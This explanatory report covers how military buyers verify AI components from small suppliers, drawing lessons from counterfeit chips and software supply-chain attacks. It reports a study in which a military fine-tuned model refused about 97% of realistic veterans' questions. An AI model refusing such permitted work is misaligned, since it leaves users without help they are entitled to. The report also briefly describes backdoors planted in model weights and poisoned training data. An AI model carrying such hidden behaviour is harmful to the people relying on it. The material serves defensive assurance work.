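# Verifying the reliability of AI bought from many small commercial suppliers

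## What buyers get when they buy AI from many small suppliers

An *AI component* is a model, or software containing one, that a buyer puts into a larger system. Its *reliability* is the probability that it does what the buyer requires, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Verifying a commercially supplied component means finding out whether it is reliable enough for a buyer who neither built it nor saw it built. This is most urgent where failure does serious harm, as in armed forces, hospitals and power plants. Buyers of microchips, aircraft parts and ordinary software have faced the same problem for decades, and they use inspections, written records, supplier audits and tests. Some of these methods suit AI better than others, partly because of what a model is and partly because of how many companies may have worked on it.

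A small supplier can build its product on a model that anyone may download. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released one such language model, gpt-oss-20b. EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that sells to the US military, trained it further on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites, and named the result EdgeRunner 20B. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from inside the company, describes the work. Here gpt-oss-20b is the *base model*, meaning a general model, usually another company's, that a supplier adapts or builds on. In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the Army's AI integration centre announced a newer model, EdgeRunner-Camo, tuned on Army data. According to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, it will go into EdgeRunner's own platform and "other systems accessible to national security partners".

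The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield platform that soldiers use on tablets, is one such larger system. Its *prime contractor*, the company that holds the contract with the buyer and hires subcontractors, is Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. The Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* records the first large award, which paid Anduril and several partners $99.6 million over 11 months. By August 2026 the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the Army has since picked Anduril, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, to bring data, applications and AI models together as NGC2 spreads across the force.

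If a model like EdgeRunner's were built into a platform like NGC2, the answers a soldier saw would depend on OpenAI's training, EdgeRunner's tuning and Anduril's integration. Most of the evidence about the tuning would come from EdgeRunner itself. The company assembled four military test sets and keeps them secret on national security grounds, though it invites any US service member or civil servant to request an audit. It publishes the model's error rates on these tests only relative to those of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, so an outsider cannot work out how often either model is wrong.

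EdgeRunner 20B roughly matched or beat GPT-5 on most of these tests. It did significantly worse on combat medicine when both models ran at their most thorough setting. Its error rate there was 52% above the reference level (GPT-5 at medium effort), while GPT-5's was 10% below. Some of the ties are also weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On cyber operations at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but this counts as a tie because 142 questions are too few to rule out chance.

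### What a model is made of

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a *weight*, and the weights together determine what the model does; gpt-oss-20b has roughly 20 billion of them. Programmers don't choose the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they come from training, in which an algorithm runs examples, called *training data*, through the model, measures the mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. A long first round of training, on billions or trillions of examples, produces the base model. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller and more specialised set, such as a large collection of X-ray images or, in EdgeRunner's case, questions and answers about military doctrine. A finished product adds ordinary software around the model. ChatGPT, for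 example, is a system that includes the model GPT-5 along with a chat window, content filters and web access.

Different companies do these jobs because the costs differ so much. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company of twenty people can afford to fine-tune an existing model. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger one.

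A buyer can see all of a model's weights but can barely interpret them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem with arms control. Inspectors could distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron signatures, even though the two shared a first stage. An outside party has no comparable way to determine from a model's weights or code whether it will escalate a conflict or carry out a launch order it should refuse. Researchers are learning to interpret models' inner workings, but a buyer cannot yet judge a model's reliability by examining its weights.

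### Who the suppliers are

In the spring of 2026, generals and investors who had previously shown little interest in small defence AI companies began calling them, according to Reuters' *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). One such company was Smack Technologies of El Segundo, California, which had 19 staff. Smack had won a Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and by October had delivered prototype software that cuts a planning process from months to about 15 minutes, but the project then stalled. It revived after the Defense Department designated Anthropic, until then its favoured AI vendor, a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Within weeks the Marine Corps was asking how fast Smack could move into production that year. EdgeRunner's Space Force contract, which it had waited more than a year for, also came through within weeks.

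Founders have an interest in describing a boom, and EdgeRunner's chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, conceded that he could not prove the Anthropic dispute had sped up his contract. Investment is firmer evidence of a boom. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) reported that Smack announced $32 million from investors in March. *Smack Technologies raises $61m as the Pentagon's hurry becomes a battlefield-AI business* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company announced another $61 million in August, in its second round of the year. By late October, Smack also had a prototype agreement with Special Operations Command, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026).

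Two worries drive the Pentagon's demand for AI from small suppliers: depending on a single company and losing the connection to a model. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described the leadership's alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Leading commercial models mostly run in data centres, which troops may be unable to reach in a war. Sherman Williams, an investor in such start-ups, told Defense One that a model 85% as capable that works on a broken front-line network is better than a more capable one that troops can't connect to. Large companies are still in the market, though. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with seven of them to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

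The department now wants speed, among other things, from small firms, and this directly affects verification. EdgeRunner told Reuters that the military expected to clear it for work with classified data within three months, a process that normally takes 18 months or longer. Saltsman credited pressure from above to cut through bureaucracy, which could mean shorter queues or fewer checks. Small firms can also reach buyers through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Defense Department catalogue of pitch videos from vendors that have already been through a competition. EdgeRunner AI has announced that it is listed there. A listing makes it quicker to award a contract, but it is based on a judgement of the pitch and gives buyers little information about how often the product fails.

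### How AI arrives and what the buyer can inspect

Auditors describe access to a model with terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines *black-box* access as the ability to send a system inputs and study the outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights, the model's internal activity and the freedom to fine-tune it. *Grey-box* access is anything in between. The paper also defines *outside-the-box* access as information about how the developer built and deployed the system. A buyer who downloads open weights usually has full white-box access but knows almost nothing about the model's history.

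How much access a buyer gets depends heavily on the form of delivery.

| Form | What the buyer can inspect | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| File of weights | The weights and internal activity; behaviour in unlimited private tests; any change to the file | Training data and earlier history, unless the supplier hands them over |
| Hosted service | Inputs, outputs and response times; sometimes logs | The weights; whether the provider has replaced the model |
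| Software inside a device | The device's behaviour under the buyer's own test conditions | The model itself, unless the contract opens it; which part caused a given error |

EdgeRunner's models run on the user's own laptop or server, cut off from any network. A buyer who obtains the model file can keep it unchanged and test the same version for months. OpenAI's contract for the Pentagon's classified networks instead limits delivery to a cloud service, so the weights stay with the supplier. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, presented this limit as a safeguard because it keeps the models out of weapons and sensors.

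Devices are harder to generalise about. *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (Terrill, 2026) describes a product that feeds real-time data to operators in the field. If such a device gives a wrong reading, the error might come from the model, a sensor, the radio link or the screen software, and a buyer who can test only the whole device will struggle to tell which.

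Many organisations that run someone else's model have the logs, the standing instructions given to the model and records of its actions, but not the weights or training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes this partial access as the most common position in practice, and illustrates its limits with a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay the parts it controls and look for corrupted documents or planted instructions, but only the model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator, who sees only the outputs, has to infer the cause with much less confidence.

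### Poor quality, tampering and later change

An AI component can fail its buyer without anyone intending harm, because it was badly made or was made well for some other job. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case that EdgeRunner's researchers found in their own product. Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a commercial model might treat as unsafe. The base model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 97.0% of them, and EdgeRunner 20B, the product built on it, still refused 96.7% after military training. Because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, the figures don't measure how often either model refuses in everyday use. They do show that the product kept the base model's tendency to refuse such questions almost unchanged, even though it had scored well on its maker's tests of military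 knowledge.

Deliberate tampering or substitution is a different problem, because someone is trying to defeat the buyer's checks. A model usually comes as a packaged file, and some file formats can hold executable code as well as the weights. An attacker can post a package online with malicious code hidden in it, and the code runs when a user loads the model. Guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries, which NCSC New Zealand publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, cites 2025 research showing that such files still reach popular sharing sites without setting off the sites' security checks. An attacker can also alter the weights to plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

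Finally, software can change after the buyer accepts it. NGC2 receives updates and security patches continuously, so the software in use differs slightly from what passed review a month earlier. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing the platform, told reporters that stopping to take it all apart for security scans "would take forever". The Army scans new software as it arrives and while it runs. During one test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. The buyer of a hosted model may get no such warning, because the provider can replace the model without telling anyone, and earlier test results would then apply to a model no longer in use.

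Distinguishing these problems is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with that of the supplier's original will expose a swapped file, but a poor model will still pass. Tests on typical tasks can reveal a poor fit but miss a backdoor whose trigger never comes up. Neither check shows whether next month's update will be reliable.

### Why it matters that the suppliers are many and small

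Buyers first struggle with the number of products. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, warned in an internal memo that the platform hosted outside applications whose security the Army had never assessed. One contained 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," he wrote, according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of normal development, and its partner Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. By August 2026 an Army official had told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessment and technical review before it enters the operational environment. These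 checks are a real improvement in security, but a code scan will not show whether a model gives a medic the wrong dose.

Small firms also have few resources to spare for showing that their products are reliable. At a company of 19, one full-time compliance employee is about 5% of the workforce. A young company has few past deliveries from which to estimate a failure rate, and if it folds, the buyer may lose access to the people who understood the model.

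Buyers quickly lose visibility into their suppliers below the first contract. Powell and Oswald (2024), who interviewed 28 people in government, industry and academia for *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, point out that a government body can have a close relationship with its prime contractor while other firms contribute further down the chain. Even a purchase from EdgeRunner alone can involve several parties. Its models may start from OpenAI's weights. Its software for running AI agents, WarClaw, builds on the OpenClaw framework, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force*. It also uses Second Front Systems' platform to get its products to troops in remote places (Second Front Systems, 2025). The eight-country guidance advises buyers to identify subcontractors and to require a *bill of materials*, a list of the parts inside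 the software, including its models and datasets. A prime contractor can supply that list only if the firms below it know and disclose what they used.

Many suppliers are also not necessarily independent sources. Williams told Defense One that the new start-ups make open models usable in classified settings rather than trying to out-train OpenAI. Two firms may therefore sell adaptations of the same base model, with the same inherited faults. Buying from several companies does protect the Defense Department if one of them withdraws its service, which was Michael's concern, but it protects much less against an error in a base model they all share.

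A buyer can check five things. It can assess whether the supplier has the people, money and working practices to deliver what it promises. It can trace the component's *provenance*, the documented history of where the model, data and code came from and who changed them. It can inspect the component for damage, hidden code or signs of substitution. It can test how the component behaves on the tasks and in the conditions it will meet in use, and test it again after each change. Finally, it can examine how the component's errors affect the rest of the system.

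## Counterfeit electronic parts in weapons and the rules that followed

The US Defense Department had trouble with parts from unknown suppliers long before it bought AI. In 2009 and 2010, companies in its supply chain found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts, often from sources that neither the department nor its contractors could name. Congress responded with rules on where contractors may buy chips, how they must inspect them and whom they must notify about suspected counterfeits.

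The department's definition of a counterfeit chip covers both unauthorised copies and genuine used chips sold as new. Much of the raw material for counterfeits is electronic waste that the United States and other countries ship to China. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in November 2011, describes how workers in the city of Shantou strip chips from old circuit boards, wash them in a river and dry them on the pavement. They sand off the part number and date code, hide the sanding marks under a fresh coating and print new markings. The new markings may present a worn commercial chip as an unused one that can withstand extreme temperatures.

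Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, a US company that tests and sells obsolete parts, visited the region in 2008. His interpreter told him that 30 to 40% of the parts brokers sold in the Shenzhen market were counterfeit. Local manufacturers reportedly knew they were buying counterfeits, saving 70% and accepting that up to 15% of the counterfeits might not work at all. Sellers told foreign buyers that the same parts were new.

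Weapons makers buy in this market largely because weapons stay in service long after their chips go out of production. A manufacturer may produce a chip for 18 months, while the system that uses it stays in service for 18 years or longer. Military demand is usually too small to keep a production line open. A contractor who needs a spare for an old system may then have to buy from independent distributors and brokers, who resell leftover stock without the manufacturer's authorisation. Senator John McCain told the hearing that some of them were "simply conduits with a phone and a desk".

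### The Senate inquiry

The committee's staff asked large defence contractors and some of their test laboratories to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The committee published the results in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). Its summary, Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), lists a total of more than one million suspect parts from over 650 suppliers. Staff then chose about 100 cases and traced them back through purchase orders and invoices. More than 70% led to China, and most of the others led to known resellers of Chinese parts in Britain and Canada. Because the inquiry counted only suspected fakes that someone had noticed, it cannot show what share of military chips were counterfeit.

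In one case, transistors from Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen ended up in equipment for a Navy helicopter. Huajie sold them to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor, which sold them to E-Warehouse in California. Thomson Broadcast, a Massachusetts company, bought them in April 2008 and later scrapped them, mixed into 72 pounds of surplus stock. The scrap went to Technology Conservation Group, a recycler and distributor. Because the transistors seemed to be in their original packaging, it sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010. Texas Spectrum built them into electrical filters for Raytheon, which installed the filters in three night-vision and targeting units for the SH-60B helicopter. One unit went to the USS *Gridley* in the Pacific. According to the Navy, a failed filter could disable the unit, and without it the helicopter could not use its Hellfire missiles on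 missions against ships.

Technology Conservation Group offered transistors from the same lot to two more customers. Both rejected the parts, and a laboratory working for one of the customers identified them as suspected counterfeits. The recycler did not tell Texas Spectrum, and Raytheon found out only when Senate staff asked about the parts.

Other cases show how a seller can defeat a sound test by choosing what the buyer tests. A Chinese supplier picked 18 memory chips and sent them to a distributor for L-3 Communications, a maker of cockpit displays. The 18 passed testing, and the supplier then sold more than 10,000 others, which L-3 accepted without further tests. By the time L-3 noticed that the chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 27%, it had installed chips from the suspect lot in over 500 displays. If a tenth of a large lot is fake, 18 chips drawn at random will include at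 least one fake about 85% of the time, but a seller can pick 18 genuine ones. Some counterfeiters also splice genuine parts into the beginning, middle and end of a reel, because buyers often test parts from those places.

Contractors disagreed with chip makers about how much the fakes mattered. A Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts are as reliable as new ones, and L-3's chief engineer on one aircraft said the company's system tests would show whether a part worked. Xilinx, whose chips counterfeiters often imitate, answered that the heat used to remove a chip from a board can cause damage that stays hidden for an unknown time. The director of the Missile Defense Agency agreed that a counterfeit could pass every production test and then fail in the field. Chip makers profit when customers buy new parts, but L-3's experience supports their view, because a chip from its suspect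 lot had already failed on a military aircraft in service.

### The covert purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated the market by buying parts from it. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the federal contractor register. They applied to join three online platforms that sell hard-to-find military parts. Two admitted the company, and none contacted its references. 396 vendors replied to GAO's requests for prices, 334 of them in China. GAO bought each part from the first vendor, among those offering the lowest prices, to give enough information to complete the order.

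GAO made 16 purchases, and none of the parts it received was genuine. Seven orders used real part numbers for obsolete or rare chips. Five used real part numbers but specified a production date after the manufacturer had stopped making the chip. Four used part numbers that had never existed.

The four orders for nonexistent parts needed no laboratory test. GAO sent the other 12 deliveries to SMT Corporation, Sharpe's company. SMT ran seven to nine tests on each delivery, and every delivery failed at least three.

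| Test | What it examines | Example from GAO's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Surface, markings and metal legs | Top and bottom surfaces of different colours |
| Solvents | Whether a false coating dissolves | Traces of another manufacturer's name and part number |
| X-ray fluorescence | Chemical composition | No lead in legs that should contain at least 3% |
| X-ray imaging | Internal structure, without opening the chip | Circuits of different sizes in one delivery |
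| Electron microscopy | Fine surface marks | Signs that someone had ground the surface down |
| Opening the package | The circuit itself | A competitor's circuit with a different part number |

All 16 parts GAO bought were fake, but this doesn't show how common fakes are, because GAO sought rare parts at the lowest prices and no honest vendor could have filled nine of the orders. SMT also sells authenticated parts, so it stood to profit from concern about fakes. The physical evidence is still strong, and some of it came from manufacturers. One delivery contained memory chips marked 2007, but the manufacturer confirmed that it had last shipped that chip in 2003.

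### Section 818 and the contract clauses

Congress acted on counterfeit electronics before the Senate inquiry had published its final report. President Obama signed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011) on 31 December 2011. Taxpayers had paid nearly $2.7 million to replace suspect memory devices in the mission computers of a missile-defence system. Section 818 of the act made large contractors responsible for detecting counterfeit parts and stopped them from charging the department for those parts or the repairs they caused. By 2016 the department allowed an exception only if the government had supplied the part, the contractor had an approved detection system and the contractor gave notice within 60 days.

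The act also required contractors to report suspected counterfeits within 60 days, and protected them from civil lawsuits over those reports if they had made a reasonable effort to check. It raised the maximum prison sentence for knowingly trafficking in counterfeit military goods to 20 years for a first offence.

The department put these duties into contracts through its procurement rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). One clause, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), lists 12 things a contractor's system must cover, including staff training, inspection, tracing parts back to their manufacturer and quarantining suspected fakes. Contractors must choose tests by weighing the chance that a part is counterfeit, the chance that the test would detect it and the harm an undetected fake could do. They must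 also pass the same duties on to their subcontractors, even for commercial products, which is called *flow-down*.

A second set of rules, in *246.870-2 Policy* (2026), covers where contractors buy chips. If a chip is in production or in stock, they must buy it from the original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers or companies that buy only from them. If a chip is obsolete and none of these has it in stock, a contractor may use a supplier it has vetted itself, but it takes responsibility for the chip's authenticity. If it has to buy anywhere else, it must notify the department and then inspect, test and authenticate the chip.

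Industry standards give more detailed guidance. SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote AS5553, which the department adopted in 2009. It ranks sources of supply by risk and guides companies in avoiding, detecting and dealing with counterfeits. AS6171, first issued by SAE in 2016, covers laboratory testing, with separate documents for methods such as X-ray imaging, opening the part's package and electrical testing. A company with an excellent purchasing policy can still use a test that misses the latest fakes. Sharpe's company, for example, had found one new coating that withstood the industry's usual acetone test.

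The detection clause does not directly bind many small suppliers. It applies directly only to contractors under the Cost Accounting Standards, federal bookkeeping rules that apply mainly to large firms, and *246.870-3 Contract clauses* (2026) excludes it from contracts that the department reserves for small businesses. A small firm working under a covered prime contractor must still meet the clause's requirements. The 2026 defence authorisation act raises the contract value that triggers the accounting standards from $2 million to $35 million, according to *FY26 NDAA*, a summary by the law firm Taft, so the clause will probably cover fewer companies. The rules on sources apply more widely. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) shows that the department kept both the clause and the source rules when it rewrote its quality regulations in February 2026.

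### Whether the rules worked

The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) is a shared database that agencies and companies use to warn each other about bad parts. It received only 271 reports of suspected counterfeits in 2009 and 2010 combined, a small fraction of the cases that the Senate inquiry later uncovered. According to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), it received another 526 from fiscal year 2011 to 2015. Defense News (2016) reported that the yearly number fell from just over 250 in 2011 to about 125 in 2012 and around 50 or fewer in each later year. Reporting became mandatory for the department's agencies in 2013 and for large contractors in 2014, when the numbers were already low.

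Officials and contractors credited better purchasing for part of the fall in reports. They also said that attention from Congress had prompted companies to search old stock in 2011 and 2012, which would have raised the early figures. GAO also found strong signs of under-reporting. The Defense Logistics Agency provides about 90% of the military's repair parts, yet it filed nine reports in five years. Before reporting a part, it generally waited for a criminal investigation to confirm that the part was counterfeit, which could take five to seven years. Across the department, staff had marked 268 reports in a separate quality database as suspected counterfeits, but GAO could clearly trace only ten of them to GIDEP.

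Almost half of the reports to GIDEP did not name the supplier, and agencies hid 29 of their own 43 reports from industry, which made the reports less useful. Despite the protection in section 818, some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them if a suspected part turned out to be genuine. ERAI, a private company that collects reports and keeps the reporter's name confidential, received over 4,000 in roughly the same period, more than seven times GIDEP's total. ERAI and agency officials attributed much of the difference to anonymity, though some of it arose because ERAI also covers commercial electronics.

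Contractors also had difficulty passing the clause down to their subcontractors. Four of the seven large contractors GAO interviewed said some subcontractors had resisted the clause because they believed it did not apply to them. Two said much of the risk came from suppliers exempt from the accounting standards, many of which sold to prime contractors that were also exempt. The agency responsible for checking compliance had not yet reviewed any contracts against the 2014 requirement. A rule in the Federal Register (2019) extended GIDEP reporting to contractors across the federal government. But officials must leave the new clause out when they buy commercial products under simplified commercial procedures, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

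Recent counts suggest that the trade in fakes has persisted. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 suspect or substandard parts recorded by ERAI in 2025, 29.1% fewer than in 2024. Most of that drop reflects a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024; without it, the drop was 7.4%. ERAI recorded 768 parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. About 515 of the 2025 parts were suspected counterfeits, compared with an average of over 800 a year in the period GAO studied. This would be a substantial improvement if the two counts used the same categories, which is uncertain. Neither count includes how many parts buyers inspected, so neither can show whether a chip in a weapon is now less likely to be fake.

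The evidence is clearer about which precautions help. Of the 319 suppliers named in GIDEP reports between 2011 and 2015, 88% were independent distributors, which supports buying from the manufacturer or its authorised dealers where possible. Avoiding obsolete chips is not enough, since 36% of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were still in production. Checking that a chip works is not enough either, since 24% of the suspected counterfeits had passed an electrical test. Another 12% had failed one, and the remaining reports included no electrical result. The share that would pass may be higher than 24%, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports.

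### What a model has in place of a data sheet

SMT could identify the fakes because it knew what the real chips should be like. Military specifications stated what the metal legs had to be made of, and manufacturers could say when they had stopped production. Inspectors can also compare a chip with a *reference item*, an example known to be genuine or good. Only some of these aids exist for an AI model, and they reveal less about whether it is reliable.

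A model has an original manufacturer, and its file can serve as an exact reference item. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, and a buyer can recalculate it on delivery. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This checks identity better than any chip laboratory can, because it covers the entire file, so the seller can't choose which sample gets tested. A *file signature* can also show who vouched for the file.

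But a buyer learns much less about quality from knowing that a model is genuine than from knowing that a chip is. An established chip maker has usually produced a design in large numbers and tested it against published limits, so a genuine chip is probably a good one. A new company's genuine model may still be poor, as EdgeRunner 20B's refusals of the veterans' questions showed. Buying from the original source also offers less reassurance, because a buyer can get a model directly from the start-up that made it and still not know how often it fails. The rule is more useful for the base model, where the buyer can ask whether the start-up downloaded it from the developer or used a copy of unknown origin.

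The data sheet is the hardest aid to replace. A chip's data sheet lists operating temperatures, voltages and expected outputs that an engineer can measure. A model's documentation usually reports average scores on sets of test questions, which can hide a serious weakness in one subject. It does not give the right response to everything a medic or intelligence analyst might ask. A buyer can write its own specification, listing the tasks, the conditions and the highest acceptable error rate, but then has to test the model against it.

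Faults also spread differently in AI models than in chips. Counterfeit chips in one lot can have different histories and fail at different times, and replacing them with genuine chips solves the problem. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so it has the same flaws as the original, and swapping one copy for another doesn't fix them. The same input could cause an error in every unit that uses the model.

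Copying also has advantages. Weights do not wear out, so Xilinx's concern about hidden heat damage does not apply to them, although a model can still fail in a situation nobody tested. A buyer who holds the file and the right licence can make new copies for decades without going to a broker. A fault found in one copy is present in all of them, so a single warning could help every user.

Such a warning about a base model would reach the right buyers only if they had a bill of materials showing which of their products used it. A model's fingerprint would not be enough, because fine-tuning changes the fingerprint but may leave the fault in place, as EdgeRunner found with the refusals it inherited from gpt-oss-20b. The counterfeit rules do not require anyone to send these warnings, because they cover only electronic parts, which section 818 defines as circuits, components such as transistors,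 and assemblies of circuits. GIDEP's history suggests that a legal duty to report would achieve little if companies feared lawsuits and agencies kept their findings to themselves.

The case of L-3's 18 memory chips is the most directly relevant to AI buyers. A supplier that writes its own test questions is choosing the sample used to judge its model, even if it does so honestly. The buyer needs questions that the supplier has not seen, drawn from the work the model will do.

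## Software supply-chain attacks and records of origin for software and models

A buyer can avoid most counterfeit chips by ordering directly from the manufacturer. Getting software directly from its maker gives less protection, because attackers have repeatedly broken into makers' systems, and customers then received malicious code as an ordinary update. Software makers have responded with records that show where a file came from, who released it and how they built it. An AI supplier can keep the same kinds of records for a model.

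### Attacks through trusted suppliers

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, which many US agencies used to monitor their networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), intruders had entered the company's network by January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. From February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that went out in Orion updates between late March and early June. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code, and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them, chosen for their intelligence value. A White House official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

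*Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by the security company FireEye, shows that the malicious file carried SolarWinds' own valid digital signature, dated 24 March 2020. Checking the signature would only have confirmed that the file came from SolarWinds. A short trial would not have helped either, since the code lay dormant for up to two weeks. About eight months passed before anyone noticed. FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

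In 2024 an attacker put malicious code into XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. The program had depended for years mainly on one unpaid maintainer. From 2021 a volunteer using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes and gradually gained the authority to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version that could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Part of the malicious code was in the downloadable package but missing from the public source code, where a reviewer would normally look. The releases also carried Jia Tan's valid signature. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code about five weeks later while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

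In September 2025 a malicious program began spreading by itself through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It started from package maintainers' compromised accounts. When another developer installed an infected package, the program stole their credentials and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages. Developers and security companies noticed the attack within about a day of the first known infected release, but a second wave followed in November.

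In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many companies' language models and that users install 15 to 20 million times a week. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public library of Python packages, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had already compromised. Through Trivy they obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM and used it to release versions that stole passwords and keys. Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times. The first of 13 user reports arrived after 79 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 72 minutes later. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the attack was discovered because a bug in the malware crashed a machine.

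LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI puts it at two and a half hours. PyPI's figure fits the 119,000 downloads better, because 40 minutes at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only about 68,000.

### Hashes and signatures

To see what records can do about such attacks, suppose a company of 20 people fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b to summarise helicopter maintenance reports. It sells an army a package containing the new weights and a small program that loads them. The army wants to know that the package it receives is the one the company made, and that the company made it from the components it says it used.

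The company must first check that it has the real base model. It downloads the file and calculates its *cryptographic hash*, or digital fingerprint. The common standard, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given one. If the company's result matches the value OpenAI published, the downloaded file is identical to OpenAI's for every practical purpose.

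This comparison is reliable only if the published hash is, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. Nor can a hash be used to detect changes made before publication, according to the eight-country guidance on AI supply chains, in the Australian Signals Directorate's edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025). LiteLLM used hashes well in its recovery. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists the SHA-256 value of every release the company audited after the attack, so users could check whether their copy was one of them.

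A *digital signature* ties the hash to a person or organisation. The company generates two related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash of its finished package. The army can check the signature with the public key, but cannot use that key to create signatures. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key approved exactly this file. If an intruder swaps the package on its way to the army, the check fails.

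A signature check still passes if the intruder gets in before the signing. SolarWinds signed malicious code without knowing it was there, while Jia Tan, who had the project's permission to sign releases, did so knowingly. A small supplier's keys may also be easier to steal than a large company's, since a firm of 20 is unlikely to have a separate security team. PyPI advises projects to replace long-lived publishing credentials, which a thief can use months later, with ones that expire almost immediately and work only from the project's normal release process. LiteLLM adopted this method after the attack.

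### Records of how the software was built

If the danger arises before the model is signed, the buyer needs evidence about the earlier steps. For the maintenance model, a useful record would list the hashes of the base model, training data, training program and resulting weights, along with the training settings and the machine used. In-toto, a free framework, provides a standard format for signed statements that can hold such records. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and describes a step performed on it. The army can then check that the file produced by one step is the file used in the next, and that only authorised people or machines carried out each step.

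SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for judging how far to trust records of origin. At the first level, the supplier provides a record of how it built the software. At the second, a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so an outsider cannot forge one that names the supplier's source code. The third level also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing credentials.

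A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a set of popular web-development packages, showed why the levels matter. The attackers proposed a change that TanStack's automated systems ran with too many privileges. This let them plant malicious code in a store of files that the official release process later reused. While that process ran, the code took a signing credential from the process's memory and published the attackers' packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions appeared in six minutes.

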